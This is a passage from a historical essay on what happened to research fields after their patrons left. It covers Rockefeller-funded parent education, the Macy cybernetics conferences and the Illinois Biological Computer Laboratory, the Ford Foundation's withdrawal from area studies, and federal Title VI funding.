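The parent-teacher associations are the other exception. Their national organization began in 1897 as the National Congress of Mothers. The Memorial had ignored it because the new experts thought the older movement amateurish and sentimental, but the Spelman Fund gave it a grant in 1930 to heal the rift. The organization already had its own members and never needed Rockefeller money to exist. It went on distributing literature and promoting discussion groups, and it had about 12 million members in 1966, according to *parent education*.

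The Lincoln School shows that a university home was not always enough to keep a project alive. The General Education Board created this experimental school at Teachers College in 1917 and gave it $6 million in all, including $3 million of endowment. The school was popular with visiting educators, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. sent four of his sons there, but it still closed, as did similar schools at several other universities.

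Child development failed differently at the leading women's colleges, because most of them never wanted it. Frank hoped they would teach it to undergraduates, but their faculties suspected that this would weaken the effort to give women the same education as men. The Memorial funded an institute at Smith College in 1925, but it disappointed its supporters, and Frank gradually gave up.

The survivors all had someone besides the patron who was willing to pay. Universities supported the institutes, members supported the parent-teacher associations, and customers supported *Parents' Magazine*. The magazine's founder, George Hecht, raised $100,000, and the Memorial secretly supplied more through Teachers College, Yale, Minnesota and Iowa, which together held most of the shares. The magazine became the best-selling educational periodical in the world. The universities controlled it fairly effectively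 in the 1920s but steadily less after that. They waited decades for a financial return, which came only after Frank threatened to sue Hecht.

Parent education might have faded even with steady funding. Schlossman attributes much of its popularity to educated women who wanted a new cause after winning the vote in 1920, and he thinks much of the advice they received was grossly inadequate. In the early 1930s, the Child Study Association decided to stop expanding and concentrate on New York again to protect the quality of its study groups. Its Rockefeller support was still growing at the time, so a loss of money cannot have forced that decision.

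## Did cybernetics decline because the Macy conferences ended?

Cybernetics declined mostly for other reasons. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held its last conference on cybernetics in 1953, while the subject was still fashionable. The field's main American laboratory opened five years later and closed in the mid-1970s, after it lost the military grants that paid for most of its work. Losing those grants damaged the field much more clearly than the end of the conferences did. The foundation probably affected the field's future more by never paying for posts or training than by ending the meetings.

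### The ten conferences

Cybernetics studies feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room is too cold, which changes the temperature it measures next. In 1942 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth told a small Macy meeting that circular processes like this could explain behavior that looks purposeful, in animals as well as machines. An animal reaching for food corrects each movement using the result of the last one, so we need not suppose that a future goal causes the present movement.

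The audience included the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Mead later said she was so absorbed in the talk that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, McCulloch and Bateson pressed the foundation for a follow-up, and the first of ten conferences took place in March 1946.

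Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of the Macy Foundation's medical office, organized the conferences. His mentor at the foundation had been Lawrence Frank, who had earlier run the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial's program for children and who joined the cybernetics group. About twenty regular members and a few guests met for two days at a time, at first twice a year and later once. They spent most of the time in discussion rather than listening to papers. McCulloch chaired every conference. The final meeting, in Princeton, lasted three days, bringing the series to about 21 days in seven years.

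The regular members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, and Walter Pitts, who had worked out with McCulloch how a network of idealized nerve cells could perform logic. Most of the group were psychologists or brain scientists. The group had already met five times when it found a name for its subject. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist newly arrived from Vienna, found the conferences' existing title too difficult for his limited English and proposed replacing it with *Cybernetics*, the title of Wiener's 1948 book.

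Von Foerster, Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber edited the proceedings from the sixth conference on. The only records of the first five are notes, McCulloch's summaries and people's memories.

Fremont-Smith hoped that the group would develop a common scientific language, but its members often couldn't agree on basic terms. At the fourth conference, McCulloch and Pitts attacked the theory of perception that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler presented. The geneticist Max Delbrück attended once, at von Neumann's suggestion, and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Whitaker (2003) argues in *The Macy Conferences* that the members never became a coherent group and remained mathematicians and psychologists. Whitaker also argues that the main ideas were already present at the 1942 meeting and that the later conferences mainly spread them.

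The foundation paid for these meetings, but not for laboratories or posts in cybernetics. This was in keeping with the wishes of its founder, Kate Macy Ladd, who gave it $5 million in 1930 and wrote that it would care more about "the architecture of ideas" than about putting up buildings and laboratories (Tudico, 2012, *The History of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation*). The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial had done nearly the opposite in the social sciences.

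### Why the series stopped

There is no clear record of why the foundation ended the series. The most detailed chronology, the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, covers who came and what they argued about, but does not give the foundation's reason for stopping. The explanations below are inferences from the circumstances.

The series may have reached a natural end. Fremont-Smith opened the first conference by calling the group an experiment and offered more meetings only if the members were excited enough to want them. The foundation also ran conferences on other subjects. Its series on group processes, which began soon after the cybernetics series ended, had five meetings. The cybernetics series had ten, twice as many, though one other series isn't enough to establish a general policy.

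The foundation's priorities had also moved away from basic research. Ladd had given it about $19 million by her death in 1945, according to the Macy Foundation's *Annual Report 2003* (2003), and until then it had mostly supported medical research. After the war the National Institutes of Health began to fund much of that research, and the foundation turned to medical school faculty and reproductive medicine, according to the Macy Foundation's *Annual Report 2008* (2008). Cybernetics did not fit that program well. But Tudico dates the shift to the end of the war, before the ten conferences began, so the shift doesn't explain why they stopped in 1953.

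Some of the best-known members left before the conferences ended. Von Neumann missed the sixth conference, and neither he nor Wiener came to the eighth in March 1951 or to any later one. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) also mentions Wiener's break with McCulloch. The break separated two of the field's founders, but the group met three more times without Wiener, and the ninth conference had more guests than any other. In opening it, McCulloch gave more ordinary reasons for the group's loss of coherence, saying that regular members had conflicting schedules and that some, including von Neumann, were working on projects too secret to discuss.

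By the last conference, the members seem to have been tired rather than satisfied that they had finished. Teuber thought the discussion so empty that he threatened to resign as an editor if anyone published it. The editors agreed to print only the papers, which appeared two years later. McCulloch, whose job was to summarize what the group had agreed on after ten conferences, wrote that they had learned "to know one another a bit better" and to fight fairly.

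The Macy conferences were never guaranteed to continue, and they most likely ended because their members lost energy. The group was therefore already weakening before the foundation left, which makes it harder to blame the foundation's exit for the decline of cybernetics.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster tried to continue the work at the University of Illinois, where McCulloch had helped him get a post. He spent a sabbatical with McCulloch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and with Rosenblueth in Mexico, then opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on January 1, 1958. According to the University of Illinois' *Heinz von Foerster*, he "essentially continued the Macy conferences" there until 1976.

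Unlike the conferences, the laboratory could employ people and build things. One early machine, the numa-rete, counted irregularly shaped objects placed on an array of light sensors. Its circuits were modeled on the idealized nerve cells of McCulloch and Pitts and worked in parallel, when most computers carried out one step at a time. The laboratory also studied white blood cells and population growth. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who had written a leading textbook of cybernetics, moved to Illinois in 1961 and stayed for about a decade.

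In June of that year, the laboratory held a symposium on self-organizing systems, which develop order without a central controller. According to Hutchinson's *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, McCulloch, Ashby and the economist Friedrich Hayek attended. Cyberneticians had thus found other money for a large interdisciplinary meeting within eight years of the last Macy conference.

Most of the laboratory's money came from the military. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller 2000) lists 25 grants between 1958 and 1974, none of them from the Macy Foundation. Fifteen came from the Air Force, one from the Navy, one from the Army and six from civilian federal agencies. The other two came from private foundations, including Wenner-Gren, which had become anthropology's patron in the 1940s.

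The dates in Müller's list show how quickly the support fell:

| Grants running on January 1 | 1960 | 1964 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are counts of grants, which varied in size, so they give only a rough idea of the laboratory's income. The university paid only a fraction of the costs, and even the secretary's salary had to come out of research grants.

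### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use. Its supporters wanted to calm campuses where students were protesting against military research during the Vietnam War, but it also cut off projects unconnected with weapons. Umpleby, in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, recalls that grant recipients had to explain how their research served a military mission. Von Foerster said that research on cognition did not, and his laboratory lost its eligibility.

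The amendment was not the only cause. Five of the six grants running at the start of 1969 had expired by the end of September, and only two new ones began that autumn, so the decline may have started before the amendment had much effect. The Air Force also closed the directorate that had funded the laboratory, and two officials who knew the work well, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, lost their positions. Müller describes this upheaval in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, using letters written between 1970 and 1975.

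The change was abrupt. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a University of Georgia researcher funded by the same directorate, had heard that his contract would be renewed with a larger budget. When he returned from vacation on January 6, 1970, he learned by telegram that there was no money at all. In July von Foerster wrote that he was in Washington nearly every second week looking for a new sponsor, and that everyone there was afraid of being fired or transferred. He had lost the officials who might have argued for him elsewhere, as Lawrence Frank had done for child development.

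Artificial intelligence, which tried to make computers perform tasks that seem to need thought, kept its military support. In December 1970, a year after the amendment, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked the Pentagon's research agency for more money in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. The agency was still supporting their laboratory when they wrote the next year's proposal, so the amendment did not end military funding for research on intelligence in general. Minsky and Papert had a different sponsor from von Foerster, and it was probably easier to argue for the military use of computer programs than for that of the philosophy of knowledge.

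Von Foerster's own work was moving away from anything the Air Force could use. By the late 1960s the laboratory was studying language and the role of the observer in science. It also taught courses in which students produced books. One book, an irreverent guide to the university, led to complaints about obscenity and drugs, and von Foerster had to defend it at a hearing.

He applied to other agencies, with little success. In February 1972 he asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years to develop a computer system that would help citizens solve social problems. The system was meant to answer questions in ordinary language, which computers of the time did badly. The foundation refused, and Hutchinson thinks this settled the laboratory's fate. Müller found that reviewers of the late proposals tended to judge them from within their own disciplines. One doubted that the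 machines could cope with human perception, another wanted a different programming language, and a third questioned whether the research would be useful to society.

By August 1972, von Foerster was paying the laboratory's one remaining secretary himself. POINT, a small private foundation, supported a final anthology, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, for which he had requested $16,000. He decided to retire in 1974. Nobody succeeded him, and the laboratory had wound down by about 1976. Müller cites an interviewer's report that ten years later nobody at the university remembered it.

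### Where the ideas went

Much of the research that grew out of cybernetics had left the field long before the laboratory closed. Umpleby traces the split with artificial intelligence to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. McCulloch and others who studied the brain wanted to understand cognition, while engineers such as Marvin Minsky wanted to build machines that could do things such as play checkers. The engineers could either write out a procedure for the computer to follow or let a large network of simple elements learn from experience. Nobody yet knew how to make such networks work, so most people in artificial intelligence chose to write procedures. Cyberneticians continued to study networks, and Umpleby points out that artificial intelligence has recently returned to them with deep learning.

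Umpleby divides the work of the early cyberneticians into four research traditions:

| Early figures | Later work |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics |
| Norbert Wiener | Control engineering, from thermostats to automated assembly lines |
| Warren McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics, which studies the observer as well as the thing observed |
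| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Anthropology, psychology and family therapy |

Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages efficiently and reliably, also developed separately. Its founder, Claude Shannon, came to only three of the Macy conferences, and engineers could use his results without accepting any wider theory of minds and societies. Hutchinson says research money went to computer science, robotics, artificial intelligence and cognitive science, where cybernetic ideas had more immediate uses. Cognitive scientists, who study the mind through psychology, computing and related subjects, took over some of the questions McCulloch's group had asked about perception and thought.

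The American Society for Cybernetics did not bring these subjects back together. It was founded in 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, by a Washington luncheon club whose members included people from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and IBM. Umpleby says the founders were responding less to the end of the conferences than to the Cold War. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously, and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap". According to the BSLS review of Ronald Kline's history of the field, *The Cybernetics Moment*, the CIA covertly supported the society.

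The society usually had fewer than 400 members. It lost a dispute with the publisher of its journal in the early 1970s and held no meetings late in that decade. After it decided in 1987 to concentrate on second-order cybernetics, its membership fell to about 100.

### Did cybernetics fail or disperse?

Kline's history supports the view that cybernetics failed to last as a field in the United States. According to Umpleby, Kline dates its end there to 1975, around the time von Foerster's laboratory was closing. Umpleby objects that the work continued, mostly in Europe, where societies, conferences and journals grew slowly but steadily. He had reasons to see continuity, since he took his doctorate at Illinois while the laboratory was running and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. But he concedes that American cybernetics programs usually ended when their founders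 retired or died. Cybernetics in America did fail if judged by university posts and new doctorates.

The ideas of cybernetics did much better. Feedback became part of engineering, and according to New Books Network's *Ronald R. Kline, "The Cybernetics Moment"*, the idea of circular causes was a major influence on mid-century social science. Von Foerster's later ideas reached family therapists, management consultants and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

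This view can give cybernetics too much credit. Whitaker notes that electrical engineers had been analyzing feedback for a couple of decades before the Macy conferences. They would presumably have continued without the conferences. Dispersal also had drawbacks. Umpleby complains that complex systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute rarely refer to cybernetics, and he says its ideas are repeatedly reinvented partly because university programs are lacking.

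Historians of anthropology describe a mixed result in their discipline. Cybernetics had faded from anthropology by the 1970s, and Mead and Bateson never made anthropology central to a universal science, as they had hoped. Yet the conference transcripts show them constantly using examples from other cultures to challenge their colleagues' generalizations. If that was the purpose of the meetings, they worked rather well without reaching a consensus. Mead was more disappointed. She told the American Society for Cybernetics in the late 1960s that she had expected real interdisciplinary research to follow, but that "the whole thing fragmented".

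### How much the foundation's exit explains

The timing suggests that the end of the conferences did not have a large effect. *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, another review of Kline's book, describes a "cybernetics craze" in the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s. If the loss of the conferences had been decisive, the decline should have begun sooner. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"* also describes a network of people who stayed in touch for three decades after the conferences, through letters, publications and research centers at Illinois and MIT.

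The end of the meetings did some harm. From 1953 until the symposia on self-organizing systems around 1960, American cyberneticians had no comparable regular meeting. The break with artificial intelligence came during those years, and an annual conference might have kept a few of the engineers and brain scientists talking. It probably would not have prevented the break, because the two sides wanted different things and had been having similar arguments since the 1940s.

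The lack of permanent posts mattered more than the end of the conferences. Illinois gave cybernetics a building and a professor but relied on the military for most of the research budget, so it protected the field less than universities had protected the child development institutes. If the Macy Foundation had paid for professorships and doctoral training in the 1940s, a few departments might have outlived their founders. Even that is uncertain, because the field's founders never agreed on what its students should learn.

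## Why did the Ford Foundation leave area studies?

Ford began withdrawing from area studies when it had to stop spending its endowment, and it seems to have completed the withdrawal because it preferred other causes. When McGeorge Bundy became its president in 1966, the foundation had just committed more than twice its income in a single year, and he cut its giving by nearly half. A smaller area studies program could have survived that cut, but by about 1975 Ford was giving the field little more than token aid. The foundation had some reason to think the federal government would take over, since Congress passed a law for that purpose in 1966, but Congress never funded the law.

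### What Ford paid for

Ford entered the field after Rockefeller and Carnegie, and it began by funding individuals rather than university centers. *The Ford Foundation and African Studies* (1976) dates Ford's first fellowships for Asian and Near Eastern studies to 1952 and its first grants and fellowships for Africa south of the Sahara to 1954. By 1965, about 1,400 advanced students had received fellowships for doctoral work or research training overseas. The Philanthropy Roundtable puts Ford's spending on fellowships at $35 million over two and a half decades.

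Around 1960 Ford turned to the universities that would employ these specialists. It gave $15.1 million to Harvard, Columbia and the University of California, which had done the most in the field. Time's *Education* reported that the whole country had produced only one Ph.D. in Chinese the year before. The grants, meant to put "crash programs on a permanent basis", paid for research and endowed professorships. An endowed professorship has its own permanent income, so it doesn't depend on the donor's later budgets.

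In 1961 Ford allocated another $21 million to build programs at Indiana, Michigan, Princeton, Yale and several other universities. The three early favorites then received a larger round of grants in 1965:

| | About 1960 | 1965 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $5.6m | $12.5m | $18.1m |
| Columbia | $5.5m | $10.9m | $16.4m |
| California | $4.0m | $7.0m | $11.0m |

The Ford Foundation's *Annual Report 1965* (1965) explains that the new money for Harvard and Columbia would help endow more professorships and construct central buildings for programs scattered around each campus. Some of the money went to international work in law, education and journalism, so the 1965 column overstates what area studies received.

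Ford also paid for work that no single university would have funded. In 1965 it gave the Social Science Research Council $1 million to hold conferences and support about 75 scholars working on China and its neighbors. The Center for Applied Linguistics, which Ford had helped establish in 1958, received $3 million for work on language teaching. More than 135 liberal arts colleges had used Ford money in the previous six years to retrain teachers, revise courses and buy books. These activities had no endowment, so they were more vulnerable than the professorships if Ford left.

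### The size of the program

The historian Robert Byrnes, in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, puts Ford's spending on international studies at almost $300 million between 1952 and 1969. That was almost double what the federal government awarded to language and area centers from 1958 to 1969. But Ford's total covers six more years, so the annual gap is much smaller, with roughly $17 million for Ford and $13 million for the government. Ford's total also includes its work abroad, while the federal figure covers only centers.

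Ford's early start mattered more than the difference between its spending and the federal government's. Ford's money was available in the early 1950s, when universities were deciding whether to start area studies programs. Federal awards came later and added to programs that already existed. Universities paid most of the field's costs, so Ford was important mainly as a source of flexible money.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the total went to area studies. Ford's accounts show $205.4 million for its International Training and Research program up to September 1965, but this included international law and overseas service for young engineers. Dividing the money by region is harder still. An analysis of one series of university grants found only about $330,000 clearly assigned to African studies. The universities also spent substantial sums on libraries and graduate fellowships that were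 not allocated to any region, and Africanists presumably used some of that money.

### When the money fell

In 1965 the program made $46.9 million in new commitments, nearly four times its previous yearly average. Many were for several years. The main fellowship grant, for example, covered three years, and a grant to the American Society of International Law covered ten. A university could therefore still be spending Ford's money some time after Ford had stopped making new grants.

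Bundy announced the cutback in his first annual report, for the year to September 1966. Time reported that he was reducing the foundation's grants from $362 million a year to around $200 million, a cut of about 45%. These totals cover everything Ford funded, from symphony orchestras to birth control research, so they don't show how much area studies lost.

Byrnes dates the sharp drop in foundation support for Russian and East European programs to 1969, when federal support fell too. In about 1975, he wrote that Ford was withdrawing "all but token aid" for foreign area programs after a quarter of a century.

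If Byrnes's total and the Ford accountants' total cover the same grants, Ford spent about $95 million on area studies from 1966 to 1969, or roughly $24 million a year. Applying the general 45% cut to the 1965 commitments would have left about $26 million. On these figures, area studies was cut roughly in proportion to the rest of the foundation until 1969, and the decision to abandon it came later. The estimate is uncertain because Byrnes may have included grants from other Ford programs. In that case, area studies received less than $24 million a year and was already being cut more deeply than the rest of the foundation.

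### Money, leadership and domestic priorities

The Ford Foundation could hardly have avoided some cut in spending. In 1965 its income was $145.4 million, while its new commitments and expenses came to $359.5 million. Since its founding it had spent $847.5 million of its capital, and most of what remained was Ford Motor Company stock. Even Bundy's reduced budget was well above the 1965 income.

The people who might have protected the program were also leaving. Henry Heald, president since 1956, and John McCloy, chairman of the trustees, both retired from the foundation at the end of 1965. Bundy had been national security adviser at the White House and, before that, a dean at Harvard, the largest recipient of Ford's money for international studies. He probably saw some value in the field, but he had to choose what to cut, and area studies had already received large sums for buildings and permanent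 posts.

Area studies also had new competition within the foundation. In the 1950s, international cooperation and overseas development were major areas of Ford's work, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. By 1965 the foundation was making what it called major efforts to expand opportunities for Black Americans. It gave about $3 million each to school programs in Atlanta and Durham and supported community agencies that worked with the urban poor. Ford made these grants while Heald was still president, so the turn toward domestic problems wasn't simply Bundy's preference.

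### The expectation of federal money

In 1962, Ford's trustees adopted a policy that encouraged them to leave fields the government was paying for. They wrote that the foundation's money should not "merely" supplement public spending on activities that were mainly the government's responsibility. The federal government had been funding language and area centers since 1958, so a trustee could reasonably conclude that area studies was becoming a public responsibility.

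The policy did not require Ford to leave area studies. Heald argued in his last report that a foundation need not leave a field where its interests overlapped with the government's, because it could test better methods and so help the government spend its larger sums well. Area studies was arguably such a field.

Ford had left other activities once it thought they had proved their value. In 1963 it decided that classroom television, which it had supported for ten years, needed no more large-scale help. It had also funded experiments in teacher training, and all but one of 42 colleges and universities surveyed said they would continue the programs with their own funds as the grants expired. The foundation's officers may have expected area studies to continue without Ford's grants too.

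### The International Education Act

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a large federal program in international education in early 1966, and Congress passed the International Education Act that year. The plan included a Center for Educational Cooperation, which would have coordinated the government's work in the field, run the new grants, and kept a register of people with international expertise to help match them with jobs.

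The International Education Act only permitted spending, and Congress had to appropriate the money separately. According to the *Washington Liaison Committee Report*, a bulletin for scholars of Africa, the November 1967 law that set the education budget for fiscal year 1968 included nothing for the act. Congress also kept existing funding for language training and area programs at the previous year's $15.7 million.

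Congress raised spending on programs under the Higher Education Act by $42.6 million that year, to $654.2 million, so it was not cutting higher education as a whole. The increase was more than twice the entire language and area budget, and even a small part of it would have been enough to start the new program. Officials postponed the Center until Congress funded the International Education Act, which it never did. In the meantime, a single special assistant, Robert Leestma, was the government's focal point for international education.

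Judging by the dates, the Act can explain only part of Ford's exit. Bundy announced his cuts in a report on the year to September 1966, and he probably planned them before anyone knew that Congress would withhold the money. The prospect of federal grants could have made it easier to start the cuts. But by 1969, when the sharp drop came, Ford had known for more than a year that Congress had not provided the money, and it evidently chose not to reconsider.

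Ford later helped seek the missing federal commitment. In the mid-1980s it was one of five foundations that paid for *Points of Leverage* (Lambert 1986), which made the public case for a National Foundation for International Studies. The sociologist Richard Lambert complained that federal support for international studies on campus was still at the "pilot project" stage after thirty years.

### The Soviet exchanges

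The academic exchanges with the Soviet Union show what Ford's departure could mean for one small organization. The Inter-University Committee, a group of American universities, ran the exchanges from 1958, and the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX) later took them over. Ford gave the two bodies almost $7 million between 1953 and 1974, while the State Department gave somewhat less than $5 million.

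The scholars had worked hard to stay independent of the government. In 1957 the Committee refused to consider highly qualified applicants from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, because of its government ties. No official ever saw the applications. Having a private patron made this independence easier to defend.

As Ford withdrew, Byrnes, who had helped run the exchanges, expected the State Department to provide more than $1 million for 1976–77, over half of IREX's budget. He feared that IREX would come to depend entirely on the government and so become its instrument. He may have been too gloomy, but IREX could still lose some of its independence even if it replaced all of Ford's money.

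### The Behavioral Sciences Program

Ford had closed a social science program before, and the scholars fared much better that time. Its Behavioral Sciences Program spent around $24 million between 1951 and 1957, according to *The Constitution of Behavioralism* (Hauptmann, 2009). The program encouraged psychologists, sociologists and others to work together to find general laws of human behavior, using mathematics and carefully designed surveys. Its planners preferred "behavioral sciences" to "social science" partly because people associated the older name with social reform and socialism.

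The trustees ended the program in 1957, which deeply disappointed its director, Bernard Berelson. He thought the program might have made enemies by starting projects itself and refusing to give departments money to spend as they liked. Ford made a last round of grants as it left, including $75,000 to Berkeley on condition that the university add $50,000 of its own.

The behavioral approach kept growing, even in political science, which had received little of the money. Behavioralists there studied parties, interest groups and public opinion, and paid less attention to the history of laws and formal institutions. Most historians of the discipline place their peak in the early 1960s, several years after the program closed.

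Hauptmann attributes this partly to university administrators. They had learned from Ford's grants that social scientists could attract outside money, and they wanted to hire people who would. When Stanford's political science department lost its theorist in 1957, the provost, Frederick Terman, began his own search for a prominent behavioralist. The department initially got the people it wanted, though one of them was a behavioralist. In 1963 and 1964 it hired two more behavioralists, Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba. Leading departments like this one trained many of the country's future professors, so a few appointments could influence the discipline for decades.

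Ford had also created institutions that outlasted the program. It spent $10.35 million to establish and endow a center near Stanford where scholars from different disciplines could work for a semester or longer. Berkeley left a $300,000 grant from 1950 untouched for eight years and began spending it after the program had closed, mostly on two new research centers.

Behavioralism depended less on Ford than this account might suggest. Some political scientists had been studying political behavior since the 1920s, and Rockefeller, Carnegie, the Russell Sage Foundation and several federal agencies also paid for such work. Behavioralism is therefore better evidence of how a well-placed idea can spread than of how a field survives without its only large patron.

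Survey research was also easier for a university to absorb than area studies. A political science department could give a survey researcher an ordinary post and teach the methods to all its graduate students. Area studies had professors in ordinary departments too, but it needed language classes for a handful of students, foreign books that few people would read, and long stays abroad for doctoral students, none of which an endowed professorship paid for.

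## Did the federal government replace Ford's money?

The federal government did not replace Ford's money. Its program for the field, Title VI, was eight years old when Ford began its cuts in 1966, and the program's funding fell by about half after inflation between 1967 and 1974. Area studies shrank, but it survived mainly because universities paid its professors. In September 2025 the government cancelled the Title VI grants. Congress voted new money four months later, but in September 2026 the White House moved to cancel nearly all of it.

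### How Title VI works

Congress created Title VI, the language section of the National Defense Education Act, in September 1958, eleven months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Most of the debate over the act was about scientists. According to the National Academies' *Legislative History*, only two outside groups supported the language section, and the director of one of them, the Modern Language Association, later joined the government to help run it. Congress intended the whole act as a four-year emergency measure. Representative William Dawson of Utah doubted that it would end so soon, because he thought temporary government agencies tended to become permanent.

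A Title VI center usually concentrates on one world region and draws its teachers from the university's ordinary departments. The grant helps it buy foreign books, run programs for schools and the public, and teach languages that attract few students. Title VI fellowships cover tuition and help with living costs for students learning a region's languages. By 1978 fellowships had cost $88.0 million and centers $81.1 million, according to GAO's *Study of Foreign Languages and Related Areas* (1978), a review by Congress's audit office.

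The original law let the government pay no more than half of a center's costs, but Congress removed that limit in 1966. According to the National Academies' *Title VI and Fulbright-Hays Implementation*, two regional experts and one language expert rank the applications from each world region, and the Department of Education funds those above a cutoff. The grants now last four years, after which every center has to compete again. Until 1973, existing centers kept their grants without competing.

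Title VI was meant for languages that American universities seldom taught. In 1959 the government gave first priority to Arabic, Chinese, Hindustani, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. It left out French, German, Italian and Spanish because students could already learn them almost anywhere. In 1961 it added Latin American Spanish.

### The rise and fall of the grants

The New York Times' *Area Studies* (1977) reports that the program had 19 centers in 1959 and 106 in 1967, and that its federal funding fell from $15 million in 1969 to $4 million in 1973. The $4 million can't be the total, since Congress provided $12.5 million in 1973, but it may be what the centers alone received. That would be $80,000 for each of that year's 50 centers, compared with an average center grant of $100,000 in 1978. The article's date is also wrong, because the text discusses a presidential commission that Jimmy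 Carter created in 1978.

The other figures are better supported. *Language and area centers established*, a historical note from the National Foreign Language Center, confirms the 19 centers, and GAO confirms the 50. The newspaper's figure of $15.8 million for 1967 agrees with the National Research Council's *International Education and Foreign Languages* (2007), which puts that year's funding at $95.4 million in 2006 dollars. The table uses the same consumer price index to convert the other years.

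| Fiscal year | Centers | Title VI funding | In 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 19 | $6.0m | $42m |
| 1967 | 106 | $15.8m | $95m |
| 1970 | | $13.0m | $68m |
| 1971 | | $7.2m | $36m |
| 1972 | 104 | $13.9m | $67m |
| 1973 | 50 | $12.5m | $57m |
| 1974 | | $11.3m | $46m |
| 1975 | 66 | $11.3m | $42m |
| 1976 | 80 | $13.3m | $47m |
| 1978 | 80 | $15.0m | $46m |
| 2006 | 124 | $91.5m | $92m |

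The newspaper is the only source for the 1959 funding and for the number of centers in 1967 and 1972. The 2006 money paid for nine programs, compared with three in 1967.

Byrnes dated the drop in both foundation and federal support to 1969. The worst of the drop in federal appropriations came slightly later, in the fiscal year that began in July 1970. But by then inflation and smaller budgets had already reduced the program's value by 29% from its 1967 level, so Byrnes was right that the two kinds of support fell together.

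The federal cuts were deliberate. The Nixon administration tried to end Title VI, requesting only $1 million for 1973 and nothing for 1974. University representatives lobbied against this, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, intervened to support the program. Congress then gave it $12.5 million for 1973 and $11.3 million for 1974. The National Academies trace some of the difficulty to a 1972 change in higher education policy, when Congress began to favor aid to students over aid to institutions.

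Counting centers exaggerates the damage. The number of centers fell by half between 1972 and 1973, but total funding fell by only a tenth. The government had begun making centers compete for grants, and it was also paying for new short grants to start international courses at other colleges. A university that lost its center grant could still have its professors and library.

### How much it would have taken to replace Ford

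Ford spent perhaps $24 million a year on the field in the late 1960s. Ford and Title VI together provided about $40 million a year. Matching that in 1975 would have taken about $64 million after inflation, but Congress appropriated $11.3 million.

According to GAO, the law authorized up to $75 million a year for Title VI from 1974 to 1978. That was enough to replace Ford's money, but Congress never appropriated more than a fifth of the authorized amount. A Ford officer who relied on the statute would have expected far more than Congress provided, as with the International Education Act.

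### Why the field survived

GAO estimated that Title VI paid about 11% of its centers' costs in 1978. The universities paid most of the rest. They had hired the professors into history, politics and language departments, so an area center could lose its grant without any of them losing a job.

The dependence formula gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose that in 1967 Title VI paid 10% of the field's costs. Ford was spending about half as much again, so its share would be 15%, leaving 75% for the universities and everyone else. By 1974 Title VI had lost about half its real value, or 5% of the field's original budget. The government had therefore cut its own support by a third as much as Ford withdrew, which makes *r* equal to −1/3. If everyone else's spending kept up with prices, the field keeps

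1 − 0.15 × (1 + 1/3) = 0.80

of its former money. A field can survive a loss of one fifth. But if Ford and Title VI supplied all of the flexible money, it fell from 25% of the original budget to 5%, so the field lost four fifths of what it could use to start anything new.

These shares are guesses, and Title VI's actual share in 1967 was probably higher than 10%, because the program was then worth twice as much as in 1978. The two funders had separate reasons for cutting and happened to do so at about the same time, so the negative *r* doesn't mean that officials cut Title VI because Ford was leaving.

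The short grants for new courses offer a little evidence on what happened when federal money ended. They lasted two or three years, after which the government expected the colleges to continue the work themselves. It had paid for 145 such projects by 1978 but did not check which ones survived. GAO's staff visited two. They were told that one had continued because it built on a sound existing program within a single school. The other lasted two more years before closing because its departments could not settle their conflicts.

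### Losses by region and language

Southeast Asian studies lost the most. It had 16 of the 104 center grants in 1972, while American troops were still in Vietnam, and 3 by 1977, according to The New York Times. People in the field generally agreed that only Cornell still had a major federally funded center for the region.

The newspaper seems too pessimistic in saying that Latin American, African and Russian studies had met more or less the same fate. The National Academies found that from 1973 on, Latin America and Russia were consistently among the four regions with the most centers, along with East Asia and the Middle East. They put Southeast Asia in a middle group with 5 to 11 centers, so it probably regained some of its losses later.

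Language enrollments moved in two directions:

| College enrollments | 1968 | 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish | 1,040,284 | 832,945 | −20% |
| All less commonly taught languages | 31,517 | 64,071 | +103% |
| Hebrew | 9,892 | 22,371 | +126% |
| Chinese | 5,061 | 10,616 | +110% |
| Japanese | 4,439 | 9,604 | +116% |
| Arabic | 1,056 | 2,034 | +93% |
| Thai | 71 | 71 | 0% |
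| Vietnamese | 19 | 29 | +53% |

Total enrollment in modern languages had fallen 18% by 1977, not 30% as The New York Times reported. The decline was in the common languages, most of which Title VI did not support, and it happened because many colleges dropped their language requirements. The share of colleges that required some study of a foreign language for entry or for a degree fell from 91% in 1965–66 to 61% nine years later.

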